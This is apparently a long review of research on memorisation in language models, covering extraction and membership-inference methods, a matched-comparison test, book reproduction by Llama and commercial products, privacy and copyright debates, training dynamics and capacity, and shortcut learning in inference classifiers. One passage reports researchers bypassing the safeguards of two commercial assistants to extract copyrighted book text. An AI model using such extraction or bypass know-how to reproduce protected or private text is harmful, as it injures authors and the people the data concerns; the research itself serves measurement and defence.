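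Near-verbatim extraction counts such variants too. It adds up the probabilities of all continuations within a fixed number of edits of the original, where each edit adds, removes or replaces one token. There are far too many to check one by one, since with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two replaced tokens. Random sampling is also slow, because it needs about 100,000 attempts to estimate a probability of 0.001 reliably. Cooper and colleagues instead keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and add up the probabilities of the finished ones that are within the edit limit. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the total probability and takes about as much computation as 20 attempts.

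In some cases, the probability of a model reproducing a passage was zero for the exact text but more than 0.85 when near matches were included. That can happen when a model reliably writes American spellings but the training copy has British ones. Near matches matter more for copyright, which also covers close imitation, than for a phone number, which is useless with one wrong digit.

A looser measure compares the meaning of texts, represented as vectors. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, looked for traces of the fine-tuning data in the output of OLMo 2 13B. In one case the model produced a maths problem with the same question and solution as a training example but mostly different answer options. The two texts scored 0.986 for similarity of meaning but 0.70 on a standard measure of string similarity, well below the usual cutoff of 0.9. String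 matching missed at least nine-tenths of the fine-tuning data that the comparison of meaning counted as memorised.

However, similar meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than identical wording. A model that had learned how such exercises usually look might produce something close to one that was not in its training data. Distinguishing this from memorisation would require checking how closely the model's output also resembles similar exercises from outside the training data.

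### Membership inference

Membership inference means judging whether a text was in the training data, even if the model cannot reproduce it. The simplest method is to calculate the model's loss on the text and classify the text as training data if the loss is low. But loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so a standard copyright notice has a low loss even if that copy was not in the data, and an unusual poem may have a high loss even if it was. A better method subtracts the loss of a second model trained on other data, which partly corrects for predictability.

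These methods do badly on large pretraining sets. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several of them on models with up to 12 billion weights and found that they barely beat random guessing in most settings. Each text is a tiny part of the data, and the model processes it only once or a few times. Texts from outside the training data may also share many phrases with texts in it, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Some methods had seemed to work in earlier tests, but the outside texts in those tests were more recent, so a method could succeed just by telling old text from new.

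The signal is weak for any single text but can be clear across many. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the fact that models retain more of what they processed late in training. For more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo models, they correlated the probability each model gave to the original training passages with the order in which the original model had processed them. The probabilities of individual passages were very noisy. Even so, in all but six cases, a correlation that strong would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million trials.

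Membership inference can help to show that a developer used a large collection even when it can't settle whether one letter or article was in it. Suppose that being in the training data raises a text's score by only 0.05 standard deviations. The best guess about one text is then right about 51% of the time, but the average score of 10,000 texts is five standard errors higher than it would be if none of them had been in the data.

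### The matched comparison

Extraction seems to provide stronger evidence about a single passage, but a model can also produce text it never saw. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a method that counts a sentence as memorised if a search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model output it. With Llama 2 13B, the search found such prompts for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. The test therefore could not show that the model had memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

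Their remedy is a matched comparison, which works as follows:

1. Choose the model, the prompts and the score in advance. The score is usually the probability of the continuation.
2. Collect N control passages that were not in the training data but otherwise resemble the passages under test in source, format and length.
3. Score the controls and the test passage in exactly the same way.
4. Calculate the conformal p-value, p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the test passage) / (N + 1).
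5. Claim memorisation only if p is no larger than a false-positive rate α chosen beforehand.

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the test passage, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005, so the passage counts as memorised at an α of 0.01. Equivalently, a passage counts as memorised at this α if it scores higher than the tenth-highest control. If the test passage were another unseen passage from the same source, it would be equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 ranks, so it would reach the top ten 1% of the time.

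The 1% false-positive rate applies to each passage separately, so testing 5,000 unseen passages would still produce about 50 false alarms on average. The number of controls also limits how strict the test can be: 5,000 controls cannot support a false-positive rate below about 0.02%. The model may still have memorised a passage that fails the test, since another prompt might elicit it.

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, all in the training data, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They prompted the model with 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the text that followed.

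When the continuation was 10 tokens long, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the controls. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction (1.84/7.54) therefore reflects text that was easy to predict, but this comparison doesn't identify which passages those were. With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the 5,000 controls, and that control contained text that was in the training data.

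At a strict false-positive rate, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, while a 50-token continuation needed only about 0.000009. Short continuations therefore produce more matches but weaker evidence of memorisation. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of training passages above the threshold exceeded the control rate by 2.64 percentage points for 50-token continuations and 1.06 points for 10-token continuations.

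These results depend on how closely the controls match the training passages. The controls are newer, a flaw that Duan and colleagues found in earlier membership tests. If the 2024 entries contain more unfamiliar names and events, they are harder to predict, and the true share of predictable text among the 10-token matches is higher than 24%. Controls that overlap with the training data would make this estimate too high. Neither problem is likely to explain the 50-token result, where the controls produced essentially no matches.

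### Memorised but almost never produced

A single book has no population of passages to sample, so Cooper and colleagues compared whole books. They paired four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, another of Meta's open models, with later books by the same authors. They divided each book into heavily overlapping windows of 50 prompt tokens and 50 continuation tokens, and scored every window. They then used the highest score in each newer book as the threshold for the older book in the pair.

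The researchers first had to remove quotations from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was certainly in the model's training data. The resulting thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

These thresholds are so small because each is a product of 50 token probabilities. A probability of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an average of about 0.38 per token, and 10⁻²⁷ to about 0.29. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, the product is about 10⁻¹⁵. That is nearly a million times the highest threshold, so it is good evidence of memorisation, even though it would take about a quadrillion samples, on average, for the model to produce the passage.

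In general, the chance that a passage with probability p appears at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 10⁻²¹, it takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of generating the passage at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage "extractably memorised" only if it passes the matched comparison and someone could obtain it within a realistic number of attempts.

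In *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the text lay in windows above the book's threshold, but only 12.3% lay in windows with a 95% chance of being reproduced exactly in 100,000 attempts. Allowing up to five edited tokens raised the second figure to 18.7%. The limit depends on the procedure as well as the number of attempts, because searching for the most probable continuations can find some passages that random sampling would rarely produce.

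### How much models memorise

Memorisation rates for a whole collection such as Wikipedia are low, but they depend on the measure. The following figures are all for OLMo 2 32B and come from two studies, so small differences between them may not mean much.

| Measure | Share of Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|
| Greedy extraction, 50 tokens | 0.74% |
| Exact text with a probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% |
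| Near-verbatim text with a probability of at least 0.001 | 2.57% |
| Matched comparison, 50 tokens, after subtracting 0.1% for false positives | 2.64% |

Lemley and Cooper cite earlier estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10% for various models and collections, and warn against treating any of them as a general rate for language models.

An average over a collection also hides large differences between works. The table shows how much of each book in the matched comparison lay in windows above the original threshold, and above one 100,000 times as high.

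| Book (Llama 3.1 70B) | Above the threshold | Above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | one window | not reported |

Each book's threshold is the highest score in one other book, so it doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate. Two unseen books would also have different highest scores, so the single window above the threshold in *Killer Instinct* is weak evidence of memorisation. Large parts of the other three books score far above anything in their matched controls, and memorisation is the only plausible explanation.

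*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is the most extreme known case of verbatim memorisation. Lemley and Cooper describe an experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book from a snippet of its opening. The copy was a 99.2% match to the original, and most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American usage. The model also produced hundreds of pages of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from the novel's first sentence alone.

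The same procedure reproduced none of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. The model did name characters who were not in the prompt, so it had learned something about the book without storing its wording. The number of copies of a text in the training data explains part of this variation, as the next section describes. Memorisation also varies between models. Lemley and Cooper report that the largest Llama 1 and Llama 2 models memorised less of the most strongly memorised books.

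Commercial products are harder to test, because outsiders usually cannot see the probabilities and the product may block some output. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a book four products reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 reproduced book text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude then reproduced up to 95.8% of a book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%.

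The researchers used different settings for each product, so the figures are not a valid ranking of how much the underlying models have memorised. A product may have a low figure because its safeguards worked, even if the model's weights contain the text. All four products have since had successors, which these results do not cover.

### How serious a privacy risk it is

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to verbatim memorisation as a threat to privacy. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 92% dealt with either memorised training data or cryptographic protection for users' conversations. Less than 8% covered the dangers they consider more pressing: models that infer private facts from harmless-looking input, agents that pass on confidential documents, and tools that gather scattered information about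 a person. In one of their examples, a research tool found the name of somebody's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. It found the name by searching, so it did not need to have memorised anything. Websites sometimes ask for a pet's name before they reset a password.

They also point out that the pretraining text that models reproduce is often already public, which is true of much of the evidence for concern. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) obtained names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses from GPT-2, some of which appeared in only one training document. The information was public, but a model can go on repeating it after the original page has disappeared. Low average rates of memorisation are limited reassurance, because a model that memorised 0.1% of a billion passages would still have memorised a million, and a single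 passage can be enough to harm the person it concerns.

Mireshghallah and Li also surveyed company policies and found that, by September 2025, the major providers of consumer chatbots trained on users' conversations unless the users opted out. This is another reason for concern, because text memorised from those conversations would not have been public.

Their count of papers is good evidence that researchers have neglected other threats, but it doesn't measure how much harm each threat causes. Comparing the risks would require knowing how often people receive someone else's private data in ordinary use. Lemley and Cooper note that researchers have rarely studied how often models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it. Most of the rates above come from deliberate tests, often with an exact passage from the training data as the prompt, so they are weak evidence about ordinary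 use.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

Courts have reached opposite conclusions on whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics that it could output. That decision is under appeal. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno in 2026 and compared memorised songs to JPEG and MP3 files, as The Freelance reported in *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The EU's highest court may not settle the question soon. In November 2026 its Advocate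 General advised it to declare the questions about training in a case against Google inadmissible, partly for lack of evidence that the articles concerned were in the training data, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Lemley and Cooper, who had found no US ruling on the point, expect American courts to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B would contain the first Harry Potter book but not *Sandman Slim*.

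## How passages come to be stored word for word

Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce the first Harry Potter book but not *Sandman Slim*, most likely because the web holds far more copies of Harry Potter. By 2024, researchers had linked verbatim memorisation to the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. Huang, Yang and Potts point out in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) that most of that evidence came from observing finished models. Observation alone cannot separate the causes, because a text such as a software licence is both common and easy to predict.

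### Copies, corpus size and model size

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of repetition by randomly assigning how many times each text appeared in the training data. They collected book passages, biographies, chats and test questions, and removed matching documents from a web corpus. They then inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and trained models with 1 or 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The inserted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

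More copies led to more memorisation. With 16 copies of a biography in the smaller corpus, the 8-billion-weight model could pick out a missing detail almost every time when given the rest of the biography, but did much worse when given only the person's name. The number of copies needed also depended on the measure. For Wikipedia passages, four copies were enough to lower the loss detectably, but extraction rates began to differ only at 16. The larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one.

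The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. Sixteen copies amount to one every 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and one every 31 billion in the larger, so the model processes about five times as much other text between repetitions. A passage's frequency relative to the rest of the corpus therefore matters more than its number of copies. Wei and colleagues used only two corpus sizes, too few to determine how many extra copies would offset a given increase in data.

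### Timing, predictability and context

A model can lose a passage it has stored. Wei and colleagues trained more models with the inserted texts limited to one part of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained on the same copies spread throughout training.

*Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a possible effect in the opposite direction. The models seemed to memorise book passages from the first 9 trillion tokens of training more strongly than passages from the next 3 trillion. This is weak evidence against the *Hubble* result, because the developers used a training method that discourages verbatim memorisation and the models recalled hardly any of the inserted text.

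Passages seen late in training are also easier to memorise because the model has improved by then. Huang and colleagues resumed training Pythia models from checkpoints at 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps, and inserted passages published after the original data was collected. With the same number of repetitions, later checkpoints memorised longer stretches. The models usually memorised less when the researchers shuffled the tokens of each passage.

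Both results make sense if a model stores only what it cannot already predict. Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's internal state for parts of the prompt with its state for unrelated text. Some of the memorised tokens changed, but others stayed the same, which suggests that the model was producing those through ordinary language prediction.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, found that simple passages needed fewer repetitions to be memorised than complex ones. They measured a passage's complexity by how far a standard compression program could shrink it. Memorisation rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so going from 10 copies to 100 had about as much effect as going from 1 to 10.

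A longer prompt helps a model recall a passage because fewer passages in the training data match it. Three common words may begin thousands of passages, while 50 tokens often begin only one. The prompt's position can matter too. *Apertus* cites earlier work in which the first tokens of a model's input triggered the strongest recall.

### Recitation, recollection and reconstruction

Models can reproduce a passage for different reasons. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorted the passages that Pythia models could continue exactly for 32 tokens when given the preceding 32 tokens.

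| Type | Rule | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | at least six copies in the training data | software licences, prayers, web page boilerplate |
| Reconstruction | a repeating or counting pattern | chapter lists, numbered lines of code |
| Recollection | neither of these | legal and religious texts in unusual versions |

The boundary was set at six copies because the loss was good at predicting which rare passages a model had memorised, but poor at predicting this for passages with many copies.

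Reconstruction isn't really storage, because a model that has learned to count can continue a numbered list it never saw. Larger models memorise more text overall. Recitation of frequently repeated text made up most of it at every model size, but recollection of rare text grew fastest, from 4.5% of memorised passages in the model with 70 million weights to 11.3% in the one with 12 billion.

"Rare" here refers only to exact wording. A verse in an unusual translation may occur once in the training data while a hundred similar versions occur elsewhere in it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites cases in which language models exactly completed passages that did not appear verbatim in their training data. A count of exact copies can therefore understate how much the training data helped a model reproduce a passage.

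### How training steps store and overwrite a passage

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined what individual training steps do to a passage. A step combines contributions from every text in the batch and from weight decay. The effect of each contribution on the passage's loss is

change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

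Sensitivity is how steeply the passage's loss responds to changes in the weights. Update size is how far the contribution moves the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the contribution's direction and the direction that lowers the passage's loss fastest. It is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the contribution makes the passage less probable. With a sensitivity of 2, an update size of 0.01 and an alignment of 0.35, the loss falls by 2 × 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.007.

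In plain gradient descent with small steps, a passage's own update has an alignment of 1. With Adam, the alignment can be lower because Adam divides the slope for each weight by the typical size of recent slopes. Suppose a passage has slopes of 3 and 4 for two weights, and recent slopes have been about 1 and 10. Adam then moves the weights in the ratio 3 to 0.4, and the alignment is only 0.70. A passage benefits most from its own update when its slopes are steep for weights that have seldom had steep slopes on other text.

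Eichin and colleagues compared 32 recited passages and 32 recollected ones with two control groups of 32 passages each that the finished model could not reproduce. The passages in one control group had many copies in the training data, and those in the other had few. In Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, the average loss of the recited passages diverged from that of the controls at about step 256, and the average loss of the recollected passages did so at about step 1,000. Both points fall within the first 1% of training.

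| Group | Alignment with the passage's own update | Alignment with other training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | negative from step 256, and falling |
| Recollected | about 0.25 | near zero |
| Controls | about 0.18 | near zero |

Other text and weight decay constantly overwrite the recited passages, so the model needs further copies to restore them. The recollected passages lie in directions that other training data mostly do not affect, so they can survive without further copies. The controls also lie in such directions but were not memorised, so a passage's own updates must also be effective. Repetition alone does not expose a passage to overwriting, because the controls with many copies did not show the negative alignment.

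Much of this happens in the lower layers, where the memorised passages were most sensitive to changes in the weights and most aligned with their own updates, particularly in the layers of neurons. Overwriting of recited passages was also concentrated in the first four layers. It was weaker in larger models (up to 6.9 billion weights), which may be one reason they memorise more.

Eichin and colleagues tested whether they had found the right weights by setting them to zero in the finished model. They first ranked all weights except the input embeddings by how much each had helped to lower the loss on the memorised passages, then zeroed those ranked highest. With rankings based on training up to step 2,000, zeroing one weight in 5,000 stopped almost all exact reproduction. With rankings from later in training, one in 50,000 was enough, or at most about 20,000 weights in a model of this size.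 The smaller interventions raised the loss on the control passages by less than 0.1.

The researchers chose the weights using the same 64 memorised passages on which they tested the result. The experiment is good evidence that those passages depend on those weights, but it does not show whether removing the weights would affect other memorised text. A single wrong token also breaks an exact match, so the model may still reproduce some of the wording. Huang and colleagues had concluded that verbatim memorisation is so closely tied to general language ability that it would be hard to remove without harming that ability.

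The study has other limits. Eichin and colleagues simulated one update at each saved checkpoint instead of replaying the original training, and they had to estimate part of Adam's internal record and omit another part. The samples are also small. At step 10,000, a classifier that used their measures together with the loss identified memorised passages with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for the loss alone, a difference of eight passages out of 128.

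### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues measured storage capacity by training small language models on random tokens. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can improve on it only by storing it. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes it worth 11 bits, and each sequence had 64 tokens, or 704 bits. If a trained model gives a sequence the probability p, one can encode the sequence in −log₂ p bits with the model's help, so

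bits stored = 704 + log₂ p

A sequence with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, for example, counts as 604 stored bits. The researchers added up the stored bits across all sequences and repeated the experiment with larger and larger data sets. The total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

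Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight for artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 for random labels, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 for adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model. Capacity evidently depends on what a network stores and how long it trains. The 3.6 figure is a lower bound, since gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

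Even by the highest estimate, a model's capacity is tiny compared with a modern training corpus. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Its training corpus might contain 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. If the model can predict ordinary text well enough that storing a token exactly takes only 3 more bits, it could store 9.6 billion tokens, or about 0.06% of the corpus, and would have no room for anything else.

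Repetition changes this calculation. At that rate, a 50-token passage takes up 150 bits however often it occurs, but storing it saves up to 150 bits of loss at every occurrence. If the passage occurs a thousand times, storing it saves up to 150,000 bits. A typical web page occurs only once, so storing it saves at most as many bits as it takes up.

Morris and colleagues also trained small models on real web text with duplicates removed. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less of each passage and began to predict unseen text better. They suggest that a model which can no longer store examples individually has to share information between them. With enough data, the models reproduced training passages no more often than unseen ones, so the passages that could still be extracted were ones the models could predict without having memorised them.

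### Why accuracy may require memorising rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that storing rare examples can be necessary for good accuracy, even though it looks wasteful when capacity is so limited. Feldman treated each class in a classification task as a mixture of many small groups. Photographs of birds, for example, show different species from different angles and in different surroundings. Some groups are common, but a long tail of them is rare.

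Suppose a training set of n examples contains only one from a certain group, and nothing else in the data reveals its label. If the group is extremely rare, the learner gains almost nothing by storing the label. If the group makes up about 1/n of all cases, it will probably come up again, and the label will be useful. The learner can't distinguish these situations from one example, so to store the useful labels it must also store the useless ones, including some that are wrong.

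The cost of not doing so is

error ≥ best possible error + τ × m

where m is the expected number of once-seen training examples that the learner still gets wrong, and τ is the average frequency of a group that appeared exactly once. If α is the frequency of a group, then

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Feldman's example has 50,000 groups that follow Zipf's law and n = 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their groups, and τ, the expected frequency of a group seen once in training, is about 0.47/n. A learner that guessed the labels of these examples among ten equally common classes would get 90% of them wrong, adding 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to a best possible error of about 15%. If no groups had frequencies near 1/n, the added error would be negligible.

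Feldman also defined memorisation by what would have happened without the example:

mem(x) = P(right label for x, trained with x) − P(right label for x, trained without x)

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) adapted this to text by replacing the probability of the right label with the share of next tokens that a model predicts correctly. A document's counterfactual memorisation is how much this share changes when models are trained on the document. If models correctly predict 80% of its tokens after training on it and 30% otherwise, its score is 0.5.

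For each collection of about 2 million documents, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents. This avoided training with and without every document in turn, which would have taken far too much computation. Each document was in the training data for about 100 models and absent for about 300. Comparing these two groups gave a score of 0.65 for a press release in capital letters, 0.28 for a news report and 0.04 for a formulaic notice about share options.

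Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual memorisation scores (correlation −0.39). The score measures only how much a model depends on one particular document. Leaving out one copy of a common licence makes little difference when the model still trains on the others, so it can recite the licence perfectly even though each copy scores near zero. The correlation is therefore consistent with the finding that repetition causes memorisation.

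### Evidence for and against the long-tail argument

The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) supports Feldman's argument, reporting that classifiers make more mistakes on new examples after researchers remove the most strongly memorised training examples. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the argument on language tasks, and a later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites its results as support. Feldman also points to private training, which limits how much any one example can affect a model and lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. This evidence is weaker, because private training also adds random noise, which can reduce accuracy in other ways.

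*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a network can combine rare examples it has memorised to handle new cases.

But many memorised examples seem to help with nothing else. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each training document affected predictions on other documents. The effect dropped sharply for documents with memorisation scores above 0.4, many of which were poor-quality text. The strongest effects were between nearly identical news articles. The argument predicts some useless memorisation, because training has no way to identify the useful examples in advance. The 2025 survey adds that memorising errors can harm a model when the data contain many of them, and that it's unclear how far the theory applies to more typical data sets.

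Feldman's argument is even harder to apply to verbatim text. Huang and colleagues note that most passages language models memorise are neither rare nor noisy. In *Hubble*, models that had memorised some of a test's questions generally did no better on the rest, and on one test of common sense they did worse. Wei and colleagues also trained models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. These models could still supply the personal details, and the larger one, given only the name, did so more accurately than the model trained on exact copies. Feldman's argument is therefore a good explanation of why a network would store a rare label or fact, but not of why it would store the exact wording of the page that contained it.

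### Text seen only once

Researchers disagree about whether a language model can store a passage verbatim after a single exposure. Huang and colleagues found that 94% of the passages Pythia 6.9B had memorised occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. They read the other 6% and concluded that they only seemed rare. Of these, about 54% were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt, 21% were variants of other texts, 17% followed a simple pattern, and 8% combined familiar pieces.

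They also tested single exposure by inserting a new passage into one batch and continuing to train. With 128 examples in the batch, the longest stretch the 6.9-billion-weight model could reproduce averaged about 12 tokens, or about 5 if the passage was shuffled. Larger batches gave shorter stretches, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. This is strong evidence that models of this size rarely store a long passage after one exposure, but weaker evidence about current models, which can be far larger.

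Duan, Khona and colleagues reached a different conclusion after studying complex passages that appeared only once, early in the training data of Pythia-1B and another open model, Amber-7B. They excluded simple patterns and checked for repeated stretches of 30 tokens or more. They then gave each checkpoint the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the true next 64. Most passages were not memorised. For the rest, the number of edits fluctuated between checkpoints with no overall trend. Some passages that a model could not reproduce at one checkpoint came back at a later one without further exposure, and adding random noise to the weights could also bring them back. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories.

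The two published examples are consistent with Huang and colleagues' explanation. One is an automatic message from a technical support channel and the other is a website disclaimer, and both kinds of text exist in many slightly different versions. A search for 30 identical tokens in a row would miss copies with frequent small changes.

Latent memories also seem to conflict with *Hubble*, where models forgot text that appeared only in the first quarter of training. Both findings can be true if most passages fade but a few persist. *Hubble* provides better evidence that a single exposure can leave some trace. One copy of a test question in 100 billion tokens of training data raised accuracy on three tests, and the questions were assigned at random, which rules out the explanation that they were easier.

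A trace of this kind can disappear from a model's output and later reappear, because a single wrong token can make greedy decoding diverge from the memorised text. If the wrong token is only slightly more probable than the right one, a small change in the weights can reverse their order and restore the whole passage. The loss on the true text would be low both before and after the change, so Duan and colleagues propose using it to look for memorised passages that a model does not currently produce.

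## Spurious correlations in classifiers and instruction-following models

The classic case of a spurious correlation in language comes from natural language inference, a standard test of the 2010s. A classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Classifiers could score well without comparing the two sentences, even though the task seems to require it.

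### Clues in the hypothesis alone

Researchers built SNLI and MultiNLI, the two main data sets, by giving crowd workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67% of the SNLI test pairs and about 53% of the MultiNLI pairs. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

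The clues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a premise, they often used "no", "never" or "nobody". To write something that had to be true, they made the premise vaguer, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal". The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this vagueness. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors." Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most closely tied to entailment.

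Gururangan and colleagues measured these ties by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive when a word and a label occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose a word appears in 6% of contradictions, 1% of entailments and 1% of neutral hypotheses. If the labels are equally common, three quarters of the hypotheses containing the word are contradictions, and the PMI is log 2.25, or 0.81. None of the words with the highest PMI for contradiction appeared in more than 8% of the contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many clues. Another clue was length, since about half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral.

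*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis, without the premise, did clearly better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten data sets. Such classifiers did poorly on the later data set *Adversarial NLI* (2019), so the clues in the hypotheses come from how people made the earlier data sets, not from the task itself.

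To test whether classifiers that see both sentences use clues in the data, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three such classifiers scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The drop suggests that it relied on the clues, although the hard pairs may be harder for other reasons too. But 72.7% is far above chance, so it probably also compared the sentences to some extent.

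### Word overlap and the HANS test

Classifiers can also use word overlap between the premise and hypothesis as a shortcut. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If each label were equally common, a hypothesis using only the premise's words would be entailed about 96% of the time.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test, HANS, around three rules a classifier might learn from such data. Each rule in the table is a special case of the one above it. The last column gives the accuracy of BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, on pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer.

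| Rule: the premise entails any… | Example where the rule fails | MultiNLI pairs for / against | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 | 16% |
| unbroken stretch of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 | 4% |
| complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 16% |

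BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test, and between 95% and 99% on the half of HANS where the rules give the right answer. It failed on the other half, where guessing would have scored 50%. Difficulty doesn't explain the failure, because three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers averaged 76%, but were about equally accurate on both halves.

BERT's training data contained little evidence against the rules. Fewer than one in a thousand MultiNLI pairs contradicted any of them, and about half of these had a negation in the premise only, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A classifier can get those right through another shortcut, treating the negation as a sign of contradiction. BERT also failed on every pair that swapped subject and object, although earlier tests had shown that it could tell the two apart. McCoy and colleagues therefore blamed the training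 data more than the network's abilities.

*UNMASK* (2026) found the same result for BERT. Models trained in the ordinary way averaged 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% accuracy on examples where the three rules fail, though the first figure varied widely between training runs.

### Which of two features a classifier learns

The HANS researchers had to guess the shortcuts in advance. In 2026, another group looked for a general way to predict which of two features a classifier learns when both perfectly predict the label. They defined 37 features of text, each with two values, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and truthful or lying. For each of 663 pairs of features, they had a language model write passages with all four combinations of values.

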